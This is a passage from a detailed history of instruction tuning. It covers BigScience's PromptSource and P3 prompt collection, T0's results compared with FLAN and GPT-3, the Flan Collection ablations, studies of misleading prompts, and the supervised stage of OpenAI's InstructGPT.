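{{premise}}
Question: Does this imply that "{{hypothesis}}"? Yes, no, or maybe?
|||
{{answer_choices[label]}}
```

Jinja replaces whatever is in double braces and leaves the other words alone. The three vertical bars separate the input from the target. In a separate box, the writer lists the permitted answers in the order of the dataset's labels, which here is "Yes", "Maybe", "No". Jinja counts from zero, so label 0 selects the first answer. The result is:

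```
Input:   Maria sold her car on Monday.
         Question: Does this imply that "Maria once owned a car."?
         Yes, no, or maybe?
Target:  Yes
```

This template leaves a stray full stop before the closing quotation mark whenever the hypothesis ends with one. A writer can remove it with Jinja's text-editing functions.

Jinja can also handle rows that don't fit a template. The writer puts the template inside a condition, and the program skips any row that produces an empty result. If a question has several correct answers, a function the team added can pick one at random or make a separate training example from each.

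### Writing, checking and reviewing prompts

Contributors ran PromptSource in a web browser on their own computers. One screen, the "helicopter" view, listed the datasets and how many prompts each already had, so people could see where more work was needed. On the "sourcing" screen, they wrote a template and saw its output for the current row of the dataset each time they saved. A third screen showed raw rows next to the finished prompts and highlighted the text that came from the dataset. Writers could scroll through many rows there to check a template, since one that reads well for the first row may not make sense for later ones.

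For each prompt, the writer also recorded some metadata:

- a name, and the paper or idea behind the prompt
- whether it asks for the task the dataset was made for
- the permitted answers, if there is a fixed set
- whether the input mentions those answers
- suitable measures for scoring a model's output

The second item was useful for T0 because some prompts reversed a dataset's task, as some of FLAN's templates did. Webson and colleagues trained on these prompts but left them out of their reported tests because the results would not have been comparable with other work.

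Finished prompts went through automatic tests, and then another contributor reviewed them. Reviewers had no simple measure of quality. They could not check for agreement, as researchers do when two people label the same sentence, because two good prompts for one dataset may share almost no words. The team therefore wrote guidelines and revised them several times.

### The guidelines

The main rule was that a prompt should be grammatical and make sense to a fluent English speaker who had never seen the task. Nayak and colleagues described the intended reader as an adult without specialist knowledge. Contributors had to write both the input and the target in natural language rather than computer code.

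Webson and colleagues also removed prompts that required counting or numerical positions. For example, some question-answering datasets store the answer as a position in the passage, but the target in T0's prompts is the text of the answer. This is closer to how people answer questions, and it avoids testing whether a model can count. Contributors could still label the options in a list "Ending 1" and "Ending 2" and use a label as the target, since the model only has to copy it.

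Contributors were to put only the answer in the target. If they wanted to use the phrase "The answer is", they put it at the end of the input. The team also encouraged them to list the permitted answers in some of their prompts, as FLAN's prompts did, because prompts without such a list tended to perform worse in early experiments.

Within these limits, contributors could write as they liked. The organisers asked for 5 to 10 prompts per dataset in varied styles, formal and creative. They also wanted a few in two plain layouts: a passage followed by a question, and a task description followed by the text.

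### Variety as a response to ignorance

Researchers hadn't settled what makes a prompt effective, so choosing a single style for all the prompts would have meant relying on an unproven theory.

Using varied prompts was a safer choice. If every NLI prompt in training began "Does this imply that", a model could learn to respond to that phrase and do badly when a user wrote "So she did have a car, right?" When the same row appears with ten different questions and the target always means the same thing, relying on any one phrase helps the model less in predicting the target. A few clumsy prompts also do less damage when they are a small part of the mixture.

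This was a hypothesis when contributors were writing the prompts, and Nayak and colleagues called it one of the questions they hoped the collection would help answer. Schick and Schütze, Brown and colleagues, and the FLAN team had all written their own prompts, so researchers had little material for comparing how many different people worded the same task.

### The Public Pool of Prompts

The group called its collection the Public Pool of Prompts, or P3. Webson and colleagues counted 2,073 prompts for 177 datasets, an average of 11.7 each. Nayak and colleagues counted 2,052 prompts for 170 datasets as of January 2022. Many datasets have several parts that need their own prompts, and counting each part separately gives a total of 269, with an average of 7.6 prompts each. About a quarter of the prompts ask for something other than the dataset's original task.

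The total probably overstates the number of different wordings, because contributors could copy prompts between datasets that share a format, as many NLI datasets do.

T0 itself used only a small part of P3. Its training mixture had 39 datasets with an average of 8.03 prompts, or about 313 prompts in all:

39 × 8.03 ≈ 313

That is roughly 15% of the collection and about half the number of templates that Google's researchers wrote for FLAN. Although P3 was much larger than FLAN's set of templates, T0 was not trained on more templates than FLAN, so any advantage from T0's prompts would have to come from their style.

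### What many authors changed

FLAN's and T0's prompts do differ in style. FLAN's instructions are short and direct. One of T0's prompts, for a dataset of question pairs from the website Quora, is written as if by a site administrator who has found two posts and wants to know whether to merge them. A real user might well explain a request this way.

It is harder to say how much of this came from having many people write the prompts. The organisers had asked for creative prompts, and a few people in one laboratory could have followed the same advice. Webson and colleagues found that T0 benefited from several prompts per dataset, while FLAN had gained almost nothing from extra templates. But neither team compared prompts by many writers with an equal number by a few, and the two models differed in too many other ways for a comparison between them to settle the question.

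Open collaboration had a clearer effect on reuse. Strangers needed to be able to write and review prompts, so the group needed a common format, documentation and public files, which also made P3 useful to people outside the project. Nayak and colleagues mentioned two early examples. Sewon Min's team trained models on prompts containing solved examples and got significantly better results when it added P3's templates. Xi Victoria Lin's team used P3's English prompts to test a model trained on 30 languages and as a starting point for prompts in other languages.

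The open call mostly widened the range of people who wrote the prompts, while a small group still made the main research decisions. Colin Raffel proposed the project and trained the models, and Albert Webson chose the datasets for training and testing.

### What they left out

P3 covered only English datasets and the English parts of multilingual ones. This was odd because BigScience's main goal was a multilingual model, and its founders had criticised existing models for being centred on English. But it was consistent with the base model, T5, whose vocabulary and training text were mainly English.

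The group also excluded programming languages, and for T0 it left out datasets that require specialist knowledge, such as biomedical ones. Its rule that any fluent speaker should understand a prompt is easier to follow for film reviews than for clinical notes. But without specialist datasets, T0's results can't show whether the method works for expert tasks, where ordinary people might most want help.

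Webson and colleagues also left out potentially harmful datasets because they didn't want to train a model to produce such text. These included Sentiment140, which consists of tweets, and a hate-speech dataset that other researchers had built from a white supremacist forum. The collection allowed reversed tasks, so a prompt for detecting hate speech could easily become a prompt for writing it. Leaving out the hate-speech dataset also meant that the model couldn't use it to practise recognising hate speech. Even with these exclusions, some answers were unsafe. T0++, a version trained on more datasets, answered "yes" when asked whether the earth is flat and whether vaccines cause autism.

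### The tool and its multilingual successor

BigScience later used PromptSource for xP3, a multilingual extension of P3. *BLOOM* (2022), the paper on the workshop's main model, reports that xP3 covers 83 datasets in 46 languages. Fine-tuning the 176-billion-parameter BLOOM on xP3 produced BLOOMZ.

Every prompt in xP3 is in English, even when the text it applies to is in another language. *Crosslingual Generalization through Multitask Finetuning* (2022) reports that BLOOMZ scored about 53% with English prompts on XNLI, a multilingual NLI dataset where guessing would get about a third right. With prompts that people had translated into other languages, it scored only 41.1%. A second version, trained with machine-translated prompts added to the data, scored 45.6% on the human-translated prompts but about 4 points lower than the first on the English ones. Users would still have got better results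 from BLOOMZ by writing the instruction in English, even for a text in another language.

Work on PromptSource has stopped or nearly stopped. Hugging Face's *Promptsource*, an online copy for browsing the prompts, shows the collection as it stood on 21 October 2022. As of late August 2025, the code had last changed in October 2023, according to Ecosyste.ms. The repository remained public, so people could still download the prompts and apply them to new data.

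## T0 and its disagreements with FLAN, October 2021

GPT-3 can do some tasks from a description alone, although OpenAI trained it only to predict text. A common explanation, which goes back to the GPT-2 paper, is that web text contains many tasks, so pretraining is implicitly multitask training. In the T0 paper, Sanh, Webson and colleagues asked whether training explicitly on many labelled tasks could produce the same ability in a much smaller model. They also asked whether training on a wider range of prompts would make a model less sensitive to how a prompt is worded.

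### One model with four held-out tasks

The T0 team fine-tuned the adapted T5, with 11 billion parameters, on prompts from BigScience's collection. They held out four tasks, covered by eleven datasets: NLI, coreference, choosing the best continuation of a text, and deciding whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. They tested a single model on all four tasks, whereas the FLAN team had tuned a new model for each cluster it tested.

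Two more versions trained on larger mixtures, which left fewer tasks held out.

| Model | Training datasets | What the mixture added | Tasks still held out |
|---|---|---|---|
| T0 | 39 | | All four |
| T0+ | 49 | Datasets from GPT-3's evaluation | NLI, coreference, word meaning |
| T0++ | 55 | SuperGLUE, apart from its NLI datasets | NLI |

For each test dataset, Sanh and colleagues ran every prompt they had and reported the median accuracy. They didn't use labelled examples from the held-out tasks to choose a prompt or to decide which saved version of the model to test. The median is therefore a fair estimate of the accuracy someone could expect from a sensible prompt they hadn't tried.

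### Results on the held-out tasks

T0 matched or beat GPT-3 on 9 of the 11 datasets with about a sixteenth as many parameters. The table shows six of them. GPT-3's scores come from the one prompt per dataset that OpenAI published, and FLAN's are averages over its own templates. CB, RTE and ANLI are NLI datasets.

| Dataset | Untuned T5, median | GPT-3, zero-shot | T0, median | T0, average | FLAN, average |
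|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CB | 33.9 | 46.4 | 78.6 | 70.1 | 64.1 |
| RTE | 51.8 | 63.5 | 81.2 | 80.8 | 78.3 |
| ANLI R2 | 32.9 | 35.4 | 39.4 | 38.7 | 43.9 |
| ANLI R3 | 33.8 | 34.5 | 42.4 | 41.3 | 47.0 |
| StoryCloze | 48.9 | 83.2 | 94.7 | 92.4 | 92.2 |
| Winogrande | 50.7 | 70.2 | 60.5 | 59.9 | 67.3 |

The untuned T5 was close to guessing on all six, so nearly everything T0 could do here came from the tuning. T0 also compared well with FLAN, a model more than ten times its size, doing better on CB and RTE and worse on ANLI and Winogrande. T0 had trained on paraphrases, which the FLAN team removed from the training data before testing NLI, but this may not have been an advantage. Sanh and colleagues cited earlier research in which a model did worse at RTE after first being trained on paraphrases.

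T0 scored lower than GPT-3 on Winogrande and HellaSwag. Its median score on HellaSwag was 33.7, and guessing would get 25. Wei and colleagues had argued that an instruction is redundant when the task is to continue a text, so the T0 team removed the instructions from the HellaSwag prompts. The median rose to 57.9, about the same as FLAN's score. The same change made little difference on Winogrande.

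The count of 9 out of 11 also leaves out LAMBADA, a dataset that requires the model to supply the last word of a passage. Brown and colleagues had grouped it with the continuation tasks. T0 got 18.7% right on the standard version, while a GPT-3 model of similar size got 72.5%. With GPT-3's prompt and its version of the data, T0 reached 40.5%. Sanh and colleagues excluded the dataset because the model has to write its own answer instead of choosing from options, and because GPT-3 had probably trained on much of the test set. Both objections are reasonable, but the result suggests that T0 was much better at choosing answers than at continuing text.

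The T0 team also tested its models on 14 tasks from BIG-bench, a collection of difficult tasks contributed by many researchers. On 13 of them, at least one of the three T0 models beat all of Google's preliminary baseline models, some of which were up to six times as large. Taking the best of three gives T0 some advantage. Tuning T5 into T0 raised its score from 31.0 to 55.4 on logical deduction but only from 50.0 to 51.8 on syllogisms.

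### Trying other prompts on GPT-3

OpenAI had published only one prompt per dataset, so nobody could tell from its results how much GPT-3 depended on the wording. Sanh and colleagues gave GPT-3 the ten RTE prompts they had used for T0. On the one identical to OpenAI's published prompt, GPT-3 scored 58.8%, lower than the 63.5% in the GPT-3 paper. Its median on the other nine was 52.96%, hardly better than guessing between two answers. T0's median on RTE was 81.2%.

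This test used only one dataset, and OpenAI hadn't confirmed that the model it sold as "davinci" was the one in its paper. But the result suggests that GPT-3's published zero-shot scores depended on well-chosen prompts, which makes T0's medians more impressive.

### More prompts and more datasets

The team retrained T0 with fewer prompts per dataset to test how much prompt variety mattered. The second column below shows the average of the medians for all 11 test datasets.

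| Prompts per training dataset | Average of the 11 medians | CB | RTE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untuned T5) | 43.2 | 33.9 | 51.8 |
| 1 | 57.3 | 50.9 | 79.2 |
| 5.7 on average, all for the original task | 60.0 | 64.3 | 74.9 |
| 8.03 on average, including altered tasks | 62.5 | 78.6 | 81.2 |

Sanh and colleagues concluded that more prompts lead to better and more robust generalization. The spread between prompts narrowed on 7 of the 11 datasets when they went from one prompt to an average of 5.7, and on 8 when they added the altered tasks, which include reversed ones. However, the first prompt accounts for 14 of the 19 points gained, and CB, which has a tiny test set, accounts for almost half of the remaining 5.

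The evidence on adding datasets is less consistent. Sanh and colleagues wrote that the medians on all five NLI datasets rose from T0 to T0+ and again to T0++. In their full table, however, the RTE median fell from 81.2 to 65.0 with T0+ before rising to 84.8 with T0++, and the medians on CB and ANLI R3 also dipped. All five were higher with T0++ than with T0, but the larger mixture didn't reliably make the model less sensitive to wording.

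### Where the two teams disagreed

The T0 team had expected its results to agree with FLAN's and was particularly surprised that they conflicted on smaller models. Tuning had made FLAN's models with 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at new tasks, but it improved a T0 model with only 3 billion.

The small T0 had a clearly higher median than the untuned 11-billion-parameter T5 on five of the 11 datasets and about the same median on the other six. For instance, it scored 85.1 on StoryCloze, but it still scored at about chance level on all three rounds of ANLI.

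Part of the conflict may come from the baselines, because tuning can lower a small model's score further when the untuned score is high. Sanh and colleagues gave the untuned T5 the same prompts as T0, and it could do almost nothing with them. Wei and colleagues, at least in their main results, gave their untuned model the prompts OpenAI had designed for GPT-3. On COPA, where the model picks the more plausible cause or effect of an event, the untuned LaMDA-PT scored 90.0 and FLAN 90.6, while the untuned T5 scored 55.0 and T0 90.8. The tuned models scored almost the same, but tuning appears to have added about 36 points to T5's score and less than one to LaMDA-PT's.

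The second disagreement was about whether more prompts per dataset help. FLAN gained almost nothing from having ten templates per dataset instead of one, while T0 seemed to gain from having more. The conflict is small, since going from one prompt per dataset to an average of 5.7 raised T0's average score by less than 3 points.

Sanh and colleagues offered two explanations. The first was that T0 was built on T5, an encoder-decoder model, while FLAN is decoder-only. T5 had also learned to fill gaps in text before it learned to continue text, and earlier research had found gap-filling to be a much better preparation for fine-tuning. The second explanation was that T0's prompts vary more in length and style, so each extra prompt adds more. Wei and colleagues explained the prompts' effect differently, suggesting that very large models may not easily overfit to a single task, however few templates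 it has.

The T0 team didn't discuss another difference, which was how much text the models were trained on. T0 trained on about a million input tokens per step and FLAN on 8,192, so FLAN's whole tuning run contained only as much text as about 235 T0 steps. Longer training could have helped the small T0, though Zhong and colleagues had found that training for too long made their model worse at new tasks.

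### Testing the model design

In April 2022, Wang, Roberts and colleagues tested the first explanation directly in *What Language Model Architecture and Pretraining Objective Work Best for Zero-Shot Generalization?*, another BigScience project, which included two Google researchers. They pretrained six models with different designs and objectives on 168 billion tokens each, then tuned them on T0's datasets and prompts. The decoder-only models had about 5 billion parameters and the encoder-decoder models 11 billion, but they need about the same amount of computation because an encoder-decoder model uses half its parameters for the input and the other half for the output.

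Before tuning, decoder-only models trained to predict the next token did best on new tasks. After tuning, the best models were instead those that had been trained to fill gaps in text and could use the words on both sides of each input token.

This is good evidence that T5 was a better starting point for instruction tuning than a model like LaMDA-PT. It doesn't fully explain the conflict, because the order could reverse even if tuning helped every model, whereas tuning had made FLAN's smaller models worse.

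The choice could also be changed after pretraining. Wang and colleagues took a decoder-only model trained to predict the next token and trained it further to fill gaps. It learned to do this 3.3 times faster than a model starting from scratch, and came second overall after tuning. BigScience followed this route in planning its large model. *What Language Model to Train if You Have One Million GPU Hours?* (2022) recommended training an ordinary decoder-only model first and considering adaptation and tuning later.

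### The Flan Collection

The Flan Collection made it possible to test the other explanation, because it used the FLAN and T0 data to tune the same model. Longpre and colleagues combined both with Super-NaturalInstructions and added examples of dialogue, programming and chain-of-thought, whose answers include the reasoning steps. The team included Albert Webson from the T0 team and Jason Wei from the FLAN team. Versions of T5 tuned on this data are called Flan-T5. Google also used the collection for Flan-PaLM, which has up to 540 billion parameters.

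The table gives zero-shot scores for a T5 with 3 billion parameters. MMLU is the exam in 57 subjects, and BBH is a set of 23 especially hard BIG-bench tasks.

| Training data | MMLU | BBH |
|---|---|---|
| Full Flan Collection | 50.3 | 26.2 |
| Without reversed tasks | 41.7 | 18.4 |
| Without balancing the sources | 45.4 | 15.1 |
| Without prompts containing solved examples | 47.3 | 27.6 |
| Without chain-of-thought | 47.5 | 18.2 |
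| Original FLAN data only | 41.4 | 28.1 |
| Expanded T0 data only | 46.1 | 26.0 |

FLAN's data worked fairly well on this small model, since random guessing on MMLU would score only about 25. Longpre and colleagues didn't include an untuned T5 in this comparison, and MMLU resembles some of the multiple-choice datasets in FLAN's mixture. Still, if FLAN's short prompts were what harmed its smaller models, the result should probably have been worse. The T0 data did better on MMLU and slightly worse on BBH, but the expanded version of that data contains more datasets than T0 trained on, so its lead on MMLU can't be attributed to prompt style. These results make the base model's design and pretraining the more likely cause of the conflict over model size.

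Another experiment counts against Wei and colleagues' own explanation, that learning roughly 40 tasks uses up a small model's capacity. Longpre and colleagues tuned five sizes of T5 on between 8 and more than 1,800 tasks. MMLU scores kept rising up to the full set for every size except the smallest, which has 77 million parameters, so even the 248-million-parameter T5 may have had spare capacity. However, performance on tasks included in the training peaked at around 200 tasks and then declined, though less in the larger models. Capacity therefore seems to matter, but it can't easily explain why 40 tasks would be too many for a model with 8 billion parameters.

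Removing the reversed tasks lowered the MMLU score by 8.6 points but made no difference to zero-shot performance on the tasks used in training. This fits T0's gain from altered prompts, and suggests that some of the apparent benefit of varied wording came from extra tasks. However, FLAN's templates also included reversed tasks, so this doesn't explain why adding templates did so little for FLAN.

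Longpre and colleagues believed that varied templates had helped, and they saw repeated improvements while developing their own, but they did not test this in a dedicated experiment. The disagreement over the number of prompts remained open.

### Misleading prompts that work

All of this assumes that a model uses what a prompt means. Albert Webson had reason to doubt it. A month before the T0 paper, Webson and Pavlick (2021), in *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?*, tested models with NLI prompts that were deliberately unhelpful. They later added T0 to the experiments. Applied to the Maria pair, their five kinds of prompt look like this:

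| Kind | Example |
|---|---|
| Instructive | Maria sold her car on Monday. Are we justified in saying that "Maria once owned a car"? |
| Moderately misleading | Maria sold her car on Monday. Can that be paraphrased as: "Maria once owned a car"? |
| Extremely misleading | Maria sold her car on Monday. Is this a sports news? Maria once owned a car. |
| Irrelevant | Maria sold her car on Monday. If bonito flakes boil more than a few seconds the stock becomes too strong. "Maria once owned a car"? |
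| Null | Maria sold her car on Monday. Maria once owned a car. |

The correct NLI answer is "yes" in every case, but someone who took the second or third prompt literally would answer "no". High NLI accuracy on those prompts therefore suggests that the model is not following them.

Webson and Pavlick wrote more than 30 templates before running the tests, and used RTE as their main dataset. With between 4 and 256 labelled examples, every model, from one with 235 million parameters to GPT-3, learned just as fast from irrelevant prompts as from instructive ones. Each model did better with instructive prompts than with at least one of the two kinds of misleading prompts, but which kind varied by model. Prompts with no added text were much worse overall. The choice of answer words, such as "yes" and "no", mattered far more than the meaning of the template.

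Labelled examples can teach a model the task whatever the prompt says, so the zero-shot results are more relevant to FLAN and T0. Without examples, GPT-3 and the other untuned models did barely better than guessing. The 3-billion-parameter T0 did about equally well with instructive and misleading prompts, and the 11-billion-parameter T0 did as well with moderately misleading prompts as with instructive ones. Only T0++ showed a significant difference between all the kinds of prompt, and Webson and Pavlick thought even its accuracy with the bad prompts was too high.

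This complicates the claim that T0 is robust. Sanh and colleagues measured robustness by how little the score changed from prompt to prompt, so a model that ignored the prompt would do perfectly. Webson and Pavlick agreed that instruction tuning made models better and more stable, but thought T0 had become "too robust". With a few labelled examples, T0 was less sensitive to the meaning of the prompt than an untuned T5 of the same size. This may explain why the T0 paper, which shares an author with Webson and Pavlick's, took no position on why prompts help.

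Webson and Pavlick's findings seem to contradict those of Mishra and colleagues, who had reported large gains from detailed instructions. Webson and Pavlick replied that those instructions had included solved examples, and that a definition alone had helped GPT-3 only slightly. This explains the GPT-3 results but not those for BART, whose average score rose from 13 to 30 with just a prompt and a definition.

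Later work mostly added to the doubts. Webson and Pavlick cited a 2022 study by Sewon Min's team in which models did as well when the solved examples had wrong labels as when they had right ones. Min's team concluded that the examples mainly show a model what kind of text to expect and which answers are possible. Also in 2022, Andrew Lampinen's team found that explaining the solved examples helped, but that it hardly mattered whether the instructions described the actual task.

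Other experiments found that the content of instructions does matter. FLAN did much better with instructions than with dataset names, and in the Super-NaturalInstructions experiments, scores were more than twice as high with definitions as with short labels. The results may differ because some tasks are easier for a model to guess. When the input is two sentences and a choice of "yes" or "no", few tasks are plausible, and judging whether one sentence follows from the other is an obvious candidate. An English sentence on its own doesn't indicate that the user wants it translated into Romanian.

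## The supervised stage of InstructGPT

FLAN and T0 grew out of research on public language datasets, while InstructGPT grew mainly out of OpenAI's experiments in training language models on people's judgments of their outputs. Supervised examples were optional in the first of those experiments, but InstructGPT's training couldn't have started without them.

### From preferences to demonstrations

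In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues trained a 774-million-parameter GPT-2 to continue stories in a cheerful or vividly descriptive style, and to summarize news articles and Reddit posts. They showed labelers (people paid to judge or write text for training) four outputs for the same input and asked which was best. They then trained a reward model, a language model altered to produce a score instead of text, to predict these choices. They used reinforcement learning to adjust GPT-2 so that its outputs scored higher.

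Before the story tasks, they fine-tuned GPT-2 on a collection of books. This taught it to write like a novelist, but the books weren't examples of the requested styles. They then used about 5,000 comparisons to train it to write in those styles. Labelers preferred the new continuations to the original model's 88% of the time for cheerfulness and 86% for description.

For summaries, Ziegler and colleagues tried reinforcement learning both with and without an earlier round of supervised training on human-written summaries. Labelers preferred the version without supervised training on 80% of Reddit posts and 74% of news articles. But that version had mostly learned to copy, lifting whole sentences from the source 71% of the time for Reddit and 98% for news, compared with 6% and 30% for the version with supervised training. Copying keeps a summary accurate, and they suspected that some labelers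 were checking for it as a shortcut for judging accuracy.

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (September 2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues began with supervised training. They fine-tuned GPT-3-style models on a filtered set of 123,169 Reddit posts, with summaries written by the users who posted them. These models produced the first summaries for labelers to compare and were the starting point for both the reward model and reinforcement learning.

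Suppose a labeler prefers summary a to summary b, and the reward model scores them r(a) and r(b). The loss for that comparison is

loss = − log σ( r(a) − r(b) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

With scores of 3 and 1, the model gives a probability of 0.88 to the labeler's choice, and the loss is about 0.13.

The supervised model also limits how far reinforcement learning can go. For an input x and an output y, the quantity to maximize is

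R = r(x, y) − β · log[ p_RL(y | x) / p_SFT(y | x) ]

where p_SFT is the probability that the supervised model gives to the output, and p_RL is the probability after reinforcement learning. If the new model is 100 times as likely to produce some output as the supervised model was, the logarithm is about 4.6. With β at 0.02, the value OpenAI later used for InstructGPT, the penalty is about 0.09. It discourages outputs unlike those in the reward model's training data, where the scores are less reliable.

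In 61% of comparisons, labelers preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those written by the Reddit users. For a supervised model ten times as large, the figure was 43%.

The demonstrations from Reddit were free but covered only one task. Nobody had a similar collection for a model meant to handle any request, so OpenAI had to pay people to write one.

### A model in use by January 2021

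OpenAI announced InstructGPT on 27 January 2022 in *Aligning language models to follow instructions*. According to a footnote, it had deployed an earlier version in January 2021. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues explained in the research paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (March 2022), that this earlier version had only supervised training.

To train InstructGPT, OpenAI needed people's instructions as well as good answers. But customers rarely sent plain instructions to GPT-3, because it responded better to text it could continue. In the paper's invented but realistic examples, a GPT-3 user who wants a summary pastes in a text and adds "I summarized the above as:", while an InstructGPT user writes "Summarize this for a second-grade student:".

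OpenAI therefore asked its labelers to write the first prompts. It trained a model on these prompts and their demonstrations, then released a beta of the model to customers. This gave customers a reason to type instructions, which OpenAI collected for later training. Labelers wrote demonstrations for some of these instructions and ranked model outputs for many more.

Labelers were probably writing prompts by about the autumn of 2020, which fits a January release. One of their prompts includes a news report of Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg's death in September 2020, and another includes an article on that month's unemployment claims. The labelers could have picked old articles later, but they more likely chose recent news.

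### Prompts from labelers and customers

Labelers wrote three kinds of prompt:

- **Plain:** any task they could think of, as long as the tasks were varied overall.
- **Few-shot:** an instruction with several inputs and their answers, such as "Give the sentiment for a tweet" followed by labelled tweets.
- **User-based:** a task suggested by what people had said they wanted to do when they applied for access to OpenAI's API, the service through which customers use its models. To protect applicants, a separate labeler first turned the applications into vague descriptions without identifying details.

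OpenAI could turn one few-shot instruction into several training examples. Five labelled tweets could make five training examples, each with a different tweet as the question and the other four as solved examples.

Customer prompts came only from the Playground, a web page for trying out models, and not from customers' finished products. Whenever customers switched to an InstructGPT model there, they saw a notice that OpenAI might train on their prompts. Ouyang and colleagues then removed near-duplicates by looking for prompts with a long shared beginning. They also kept at most about 200 prompts per user and discarded training prompts that contained personal information. (The announcement describes this last step a little differently, with people deleting the personal details from the prompts.)

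OpenAI put all of each user's prompts in just one of the training, validation and test sets, so that similar prompts from one customer would not appear in more than one set. The paper's main text refers to individual users, while its appendix refers to organizations. This is a weaker test than FLAN's or T0's because it holds out users rather than tasks, and the training set could contain the same kind of request from another customer.

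These are the numbers of prompts in each dataset:

| Dataset | Written by labelers | Sent by customers |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations, training | 11,295 | 1,430 |
| Demonstrations, validation | 1,550 | 103 |
| Rankings for the reward model, training | 6,623 | 26,584 |
| Reinforcement learning, training | 0 | 31,144 |

Labelers wrote 89% of the training prompts in the supervised stage. In the conference version of the paper, Ouyang and colleagues described their prompts as mostly from customers, with "a small number of labeler-written prompts", but that description is true of reinforcement learning and roughly true of the rankings, not of the supervised stage. Customers using the January 2021 model supplied far more prompts for the two later stages.

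The figure of 11,295 also overstates the variety of the labelers' prompts, since several examples could share one instruction. The lengths are consistent with this. Labeler-written prompts have a median of 324 tokens and their demonstrations only 18, as one would expect if many prompts contained many solved examples and ended in a short answer. For customer prompts, the medians are 67 and 39. Customers in the training set contributed an average of 1.65 prompts with demonstrations, which implies about 870 customers, so the cap of 200 prompts per customer could hardly have affected this stage.

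At least 96% of the data was in English. About 18% of the training prompts with demonstrations gave the start of a text to continue instead of an instruction, and about a quarter contained an explicit constraint, such as a length limit.

### What a demonstration looked like

Labelers had to work out what the user wanted, and could skip a prompt if it was too unclear. When helpfulness conflicted with truthfulness or avoiding harm, OpenAI told them to put helpfulness first in the training data. Here are two of the labelers' own prompts, slightly condensed, with the demonstrations:

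| Prompt | Demonstration |
|---|---|
| (A definition of "serendipity") Use the word in a sentence. | Running into Margaret and being introduced to Tom was a fortunate stroke of serendipity. |
| Create a shopping list from this recipe: (directions for zucchini stuffed with beef, vegetables and cheese) | Zucchini, beef, onion, mushroom, peppers, cheese, ketchup, salt, pepper |

GPT-3 continued the text when given the same prompts. It produced three more definitions of "serendipity", each followed by the same request for a sentence, and it answered the recipe prompt with baking directions. The demonstrations are short and ordinary, but they train the model to follow a prompt with a reply.

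The demonstrations weren't always correct. One prompt included an article on unemployment and asked for one good sign and one bad sign for the job market. The labeler wrote that weekly claims had risen from 860,000, but the article gives 866,000. Supervised training raises the probability of such an error along with the rest of the answer. Stiennon and colleagues had already identified this weakness in training on demonstrations, which requires the model to assign probability to bad demonstrations as well as good ones.

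### Sixteen passes through the data

Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 models of 1.3 billion, 6 billion and 175 billion parameters. They went through the demonstrations 16 times, or for 16 epochs. The largest model processed eight examples per step, which comes to

12,725 × 16 / 8 = 25,450 steps

The learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment, started at 5.03 × 10⁻⁶ for the largest model and fell gradually to a tenth of that. The smaller models used 9.65 × 10⁻⁶ and batches of 32. To reduce memorization, training used dropout of 0.2, which randomly sets a fifth of certain internal values to zero at each step.

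The validation loss, which falls as the model gives more probability to demonstrations outside its training data, was lowest after about one epoch. Researchers usually stop training when this loss starts to rise, but Ouyang and colleagues continued because longer training improved both the reward model's scores and people's ratings of the outputs.

They didn't explain in detail why the measures disagreed, but the likely reason is that the loss depends on the labeler's exact words. Suppose the labeler's answer to the free request about Maria's car begins with "Yes", and after one epoch the model gives that word a probability of 0.3. The loss for the word is 1.2. After 16 epochs, the model might strongly favor "Right" and give "Yes" only 0.05, which raises the loss to 3.0 even though a user would be equally happy with either opening. Stiennon and colleagues had made the related point that this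 kind of training doesn't distinguish serious errors, such as invented facts, from the choice of one synonym over another.

The model may also become too confident about exact wording while improving in ways that hardly affect the loss, such as answering a question instead of continuing it. A user reading one output will notice whether the model answered, but not the overconfidence. FLAN and T0 had less of this problem because many of their tasks had a fixed list of answers.

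OpenAI chose the final supervised models by their reward-model scores on the validation prompts. The reward model had learned from labelers' rankings, so human preferences had some influence on the models the paper calls "supervised". The rankings didn't change the parameters directly, but they helped decide how long to train and which version to keep. This may have given the models a small advantage over ones chosen by validation loss.

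Reinforcement learning started from separate supervised models, which Ouyang and colleagues trained for only two epochs with 10% pretraining data mixed in. They also tried one epoch and other amounts of pretraining data, but the choice seemed to make little difference after reinforcement learning. The paper's main supervised models, trained for 16 epochs, served mainly as a baseline to show how well a model could do with demonstrations alone. Labelers preferred these models' outputs to GPT-3's, even when GPT-3 had a carefully chosen few-shot prompt, but preferred the outputs of the models trained with reinforcement learning to both.

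### Which models the public could use

OpenAI used the name "InstructGPT" for models trained in different ways. It later published an index of its models for researchers that separated them:

| Training method | What the model learned from | Models in the API |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) | Demonstrations by people | davinci-instruct-beta |
| FeedME ("feedback made easy") | Demonstrations, plus model outputs that labelers rated 7 out of 7 | text-davinci-001, text-davinci-002 and two smaller models |
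| Reinforcement learning (PPO, the name of the algorithm) | A reward model fitted to people's comparisons | text-davinci-003 |

FeedME is still supervised training. Labelers rate outputs from existing models, and the best outputs become additional target texts. Tuning requires no reward model, and the model being tuned does not have to generate answers for scoring. But the outputs came from all of OpenAI's models, so some may have come from models trained with reinforcement learning.

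Customers who tried the instruction-following beta in 2021 were therefore using a model tuned on demonstrations. In January 2022, OpenAI made updated InstructGPT models the default, and these were evidently the first FeedME models. Text-davinci-002 followed later that year. Text-davinci-003, released in late 2022, was the first model in the API that the index lists as trained with reinforcement learning.

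OpenAI's announcement could give the impression that the deployed InstructGPT models were trained with reinforcement learning. OpenAI called reinforcement learning from human feedback its "core technique" and presented InstructGPT as the new default in the API. In a footnote, it said that the deployed models used the same human data but a "similar but slightly different training method", and it didn't explain the difference. The deployed models left out the reinforcement learning, which is a large difference for anyone comparing training methods.

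The "InstructGPT" that Tk-Instruct beat on Super-NaturalInstructions was text-davinci-001, so that result doesn't show how Tk-Instruct would compare with a model trained by reinforcement learning. Mishra and colleagues' davinci-instruct was probably tuned on demonstrations alone. Comparing OpenAI's models with one another doesn't isolate the effect of each training method either. OpenAI warned that models trained by the same method might have used different data, and text-davinci-001 is a GPT-3 model, while text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 belong to the later GPT-3.5 series.

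### Parallel work on FLAN and T0

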